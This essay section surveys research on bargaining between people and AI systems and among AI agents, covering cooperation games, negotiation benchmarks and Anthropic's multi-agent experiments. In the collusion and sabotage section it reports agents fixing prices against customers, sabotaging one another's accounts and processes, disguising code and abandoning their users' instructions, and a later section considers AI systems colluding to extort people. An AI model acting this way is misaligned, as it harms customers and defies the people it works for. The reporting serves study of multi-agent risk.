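At present, people mostly have more bargaining power than AI systems, because a developer can retire a model and replace it. AI systems, or whoever controls them, would have the advantage if they no longer needed human work and approval. This conclusion rests on reasoning, since nobody has run an experiment in which an AI system gradually stops needing its human partner.

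### How people respond to AI on the other side

Refusal protects people from extortion only if they notice the unequal split. Noticing it may be harder when software bargains for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for volunteers, and some runs mixed the stronger Opus model with the smaller Haiku. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the weaker agents got worse deals and didn't notice.

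People who bargain for themselves may not do better than a language model would. *PieArena* (2026) compared language models with people in 167 negotiation sessions at an elite business school and reported that leading models now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

People may also change their behaviour before any AI system has done anything to them. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) recruited 241 people to play two games in groups of four. The main comparison involves 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. About half of them knew that nobody in their group was allowed to use it, while the others knew that some members might be using it.

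In one game, each player had 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each of the four members, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor with less. In the other game, players chose how many of 20 hours to work on a joint project, and the lowest choice in the group determined what everyone got from the project.

| | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
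|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 |
| Hours of effort | 12.62 | 10.40 |
| What players thought others considered an appropriate contribution | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| What players expected others to contribute | 7.79 | 7.28 |
| Share who contributed more when others did | 73% | 80% |

Contributions were 22% lower and effort was 18% lower when others might use AI. The fall in effort surprised Atella-Suri and Kube, who had expected people to trust that AI-assisted partners would see that high effort paid best for everyone. Players also felt less close to group members who might use AI.

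The difference in what people expected others to contribute could be due to chance, so fear of selfish partners doesn't clearly explain the lower contributions. The perceived standard of behaviour changed more than these expectations did. About as many people still adjusted their contributions to match those of others, but they adjusted them less.

These results are modest, with one-sided p-values of 0.042 for contributions and 0.031 for effort. Each game lasted only one round, so the results measure how people begin, when nobody can yet punish a selfish partner or build a reputation. A low opening contribution matters more in a repeated game, because partners who reciprocate will contribute little in return.

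The suspicion may be justified for some AI systems but not others. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots how much to contribute, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing the full 20 tokens in 54 of 100.

Other studies differ on how much a partner's identity matters. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which software drew more cooperation than humans did in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, until people learned they were playing a bot. But *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how members behave, not on their identity. Both could be right if people initially expect less of a partner they know is an AI, and repeated experience then replaces those expectations.

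Contributing less to a whole group isn't a way of bargaining, because it lowers everyone's payoff, including that of partners who never used AI, and gives an AI system no reason to improve its terms.

### How AI systems divide the gains with each other

The same advantages can arise between two AI systems. A system that stays fixed or anticipates its opponent's learning can exploit one that learns naively from each encounter, as M-FOS did with naive learners. An agent's patience again depends on the deadlines of the people or companies it represents.

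Reputation works differently, though, because many agents exist for only one task. Anthropic points out that such agents have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Retaliation is therefore little threat to them, so a threat has to affect someone who will still be around, such as the agent's owner or the company that made the model.

When AI systems can leave, partners that concede little do seem to lose business. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bought from suppliers with scripted bargaining styles. The suppliers that conceded least made up 48 of the 424 honest suppliers, about 11%, but received only 4.8% of the models' spending with honest suppliers. Each of the five easier types received at least 14%.

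Long relationships protected buyers less. When buying the same item from the same honest supplier again, 16 of the 18 models paid more than they would have if the prices they had already negotiated had come in random order. These buyers could have built on earlier concessions, but their prices tended to rise.

How two models divide the gains from a trade depends heavily on which models they are. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max bargained over supply contracts. The table shows how the gains were split when the buyer was GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro:

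| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3-Pro | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | Gemini-3-Pro | 79.0% |

Gemini got more than half when it bargained with GPT, whichever of them was selling. But no model's bargaining power was fixed. GPT's share as a buyer ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the seller, and was lowest against another copy of itself.

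All 1,440 negotiations between different models ended in agreement. That is efficient, but it also means no agent carried out a threat to walk away. An agent that always settles gives its partner little reason to offer more. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) similarly found that leading models closed 86% to 98% of deals, while their shares of the gains differed by up to 50 percentage points.

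These unequal splits don't seem to come from calculated extortion. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents information about what their partners valued. The agents understood it early and accurately but didn't reliably get better terms. They often conceded what the partner wanted without getting something valuable in return, and opening offers largely decided the outcome. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual turns look more strategic but didn't make the final deals more efficient.

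An agent that makes an ambitious first offer may therefore do well now but lose its advantage against a better negotiator. Instructions seem to affect outcomes less than the choice of model does. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times, and changing the model altered the negotiating outcomes more than changing the instructions did.

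Instructions still make some difference. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents with prompts written by competition entrants, and found that warmer agents tended to get better results. According to MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but more often failed to reach a deal. As with extortion in large tournaments, being hard on every partner hurts an agent's results, even if it helps with some of them.

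Yale University has also announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement, summarised in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), says the study helps explain which system comes out ahead and why, but it doesn't name the models or the winner. So it can't yet show whether a model's bargaining power depends on its opponent.

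### Collusion and sabotage among copies

Most of these negotiations end once the agents agree. Anthropic's multi-agent experiments are closer to a repeated game, because the agents kept affecting one another and could respond to what the others did.

In one Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product and had the same wholesale cost. Each was to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

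For the sellers, this is successful cooperation with an even split. The customers pay for it and have no way to retaliate within the game. Cooperation among AI systems can therefore be fair between the systems while reducing everyone else's bargaining power.

In another experiment, three copies of one model had incompatible goals. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every Claude model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

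This resembles Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma, since only one language could win and nobody had a working program while the fight continued. Locking the others out is literally a commitment, because they can't respond afterwards. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended, while 98% of episodes with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

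Greater ability alone doesn't explain the difference, because it also helped agents use force sooner. Agents running Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to let a performance contest decide. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their users' instructions. Settlements like these are peaceful but can still be lopsided, and the users had no part in them.

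### When AI systems recognise each other

Two copies of one model may be able to avoid extortion in the extort-or-comply game. If they have the same information and are certain to make the same choice, one can't extort while the other complies. Either both extort and get 1 point each, or both comply and get 3 each, so an agent that understood this would comply.

Anthropic's results show how easily cooperation between similar agents can fail. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. In the contest over programming languages, the agents were copies but had different instructions, so they had no reason to expect identical choices. Similar agents are safe partners only if they reason about their similarity and the prospect of mutual cooperation outweighs whatever divides them.

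A stricter method requires proof of similarity instead of a guess. *LLMs as trusted mediators* describes a program that cooperates if its opponent's program is identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, even if the game lasts only one round. But each player must inspect the other's program and verify that it is the one that will run. Companies with secret models can't easily allow this, and the test for identical programs fails if one company changes a single line of its program.

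Agents that can verify each other's commitments must still choose which commitments to make. If Alice can prove that her program will extort Bob and never change, Bob's best reply is to comply, so whoever proves this first has the advantage. If both commit to extortion before seeing the other's proof, they are stuck at 1 point each. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining may fail even between superintelligent systems that faithfully serve their developers, and that the developers may be well placed to prevent this by coordinating in advance.

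AI systems that could reliably recognise each other could act like tag-based extortioners, cooperating with each other for 3 points each and extorting people for up to 3.73 points when they complied. People could refuse to comply or learn to recognise the tag, but the systems would no longer lose points by extorting each other.

No experiment has shown AI systems doing this to people. The price agreements come closest, although the agents in them did not play against humans and needed no special signal to coordinate. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, agents that could identify other learners from the start of training never learned to cooperate with them, which suggests a different risk.
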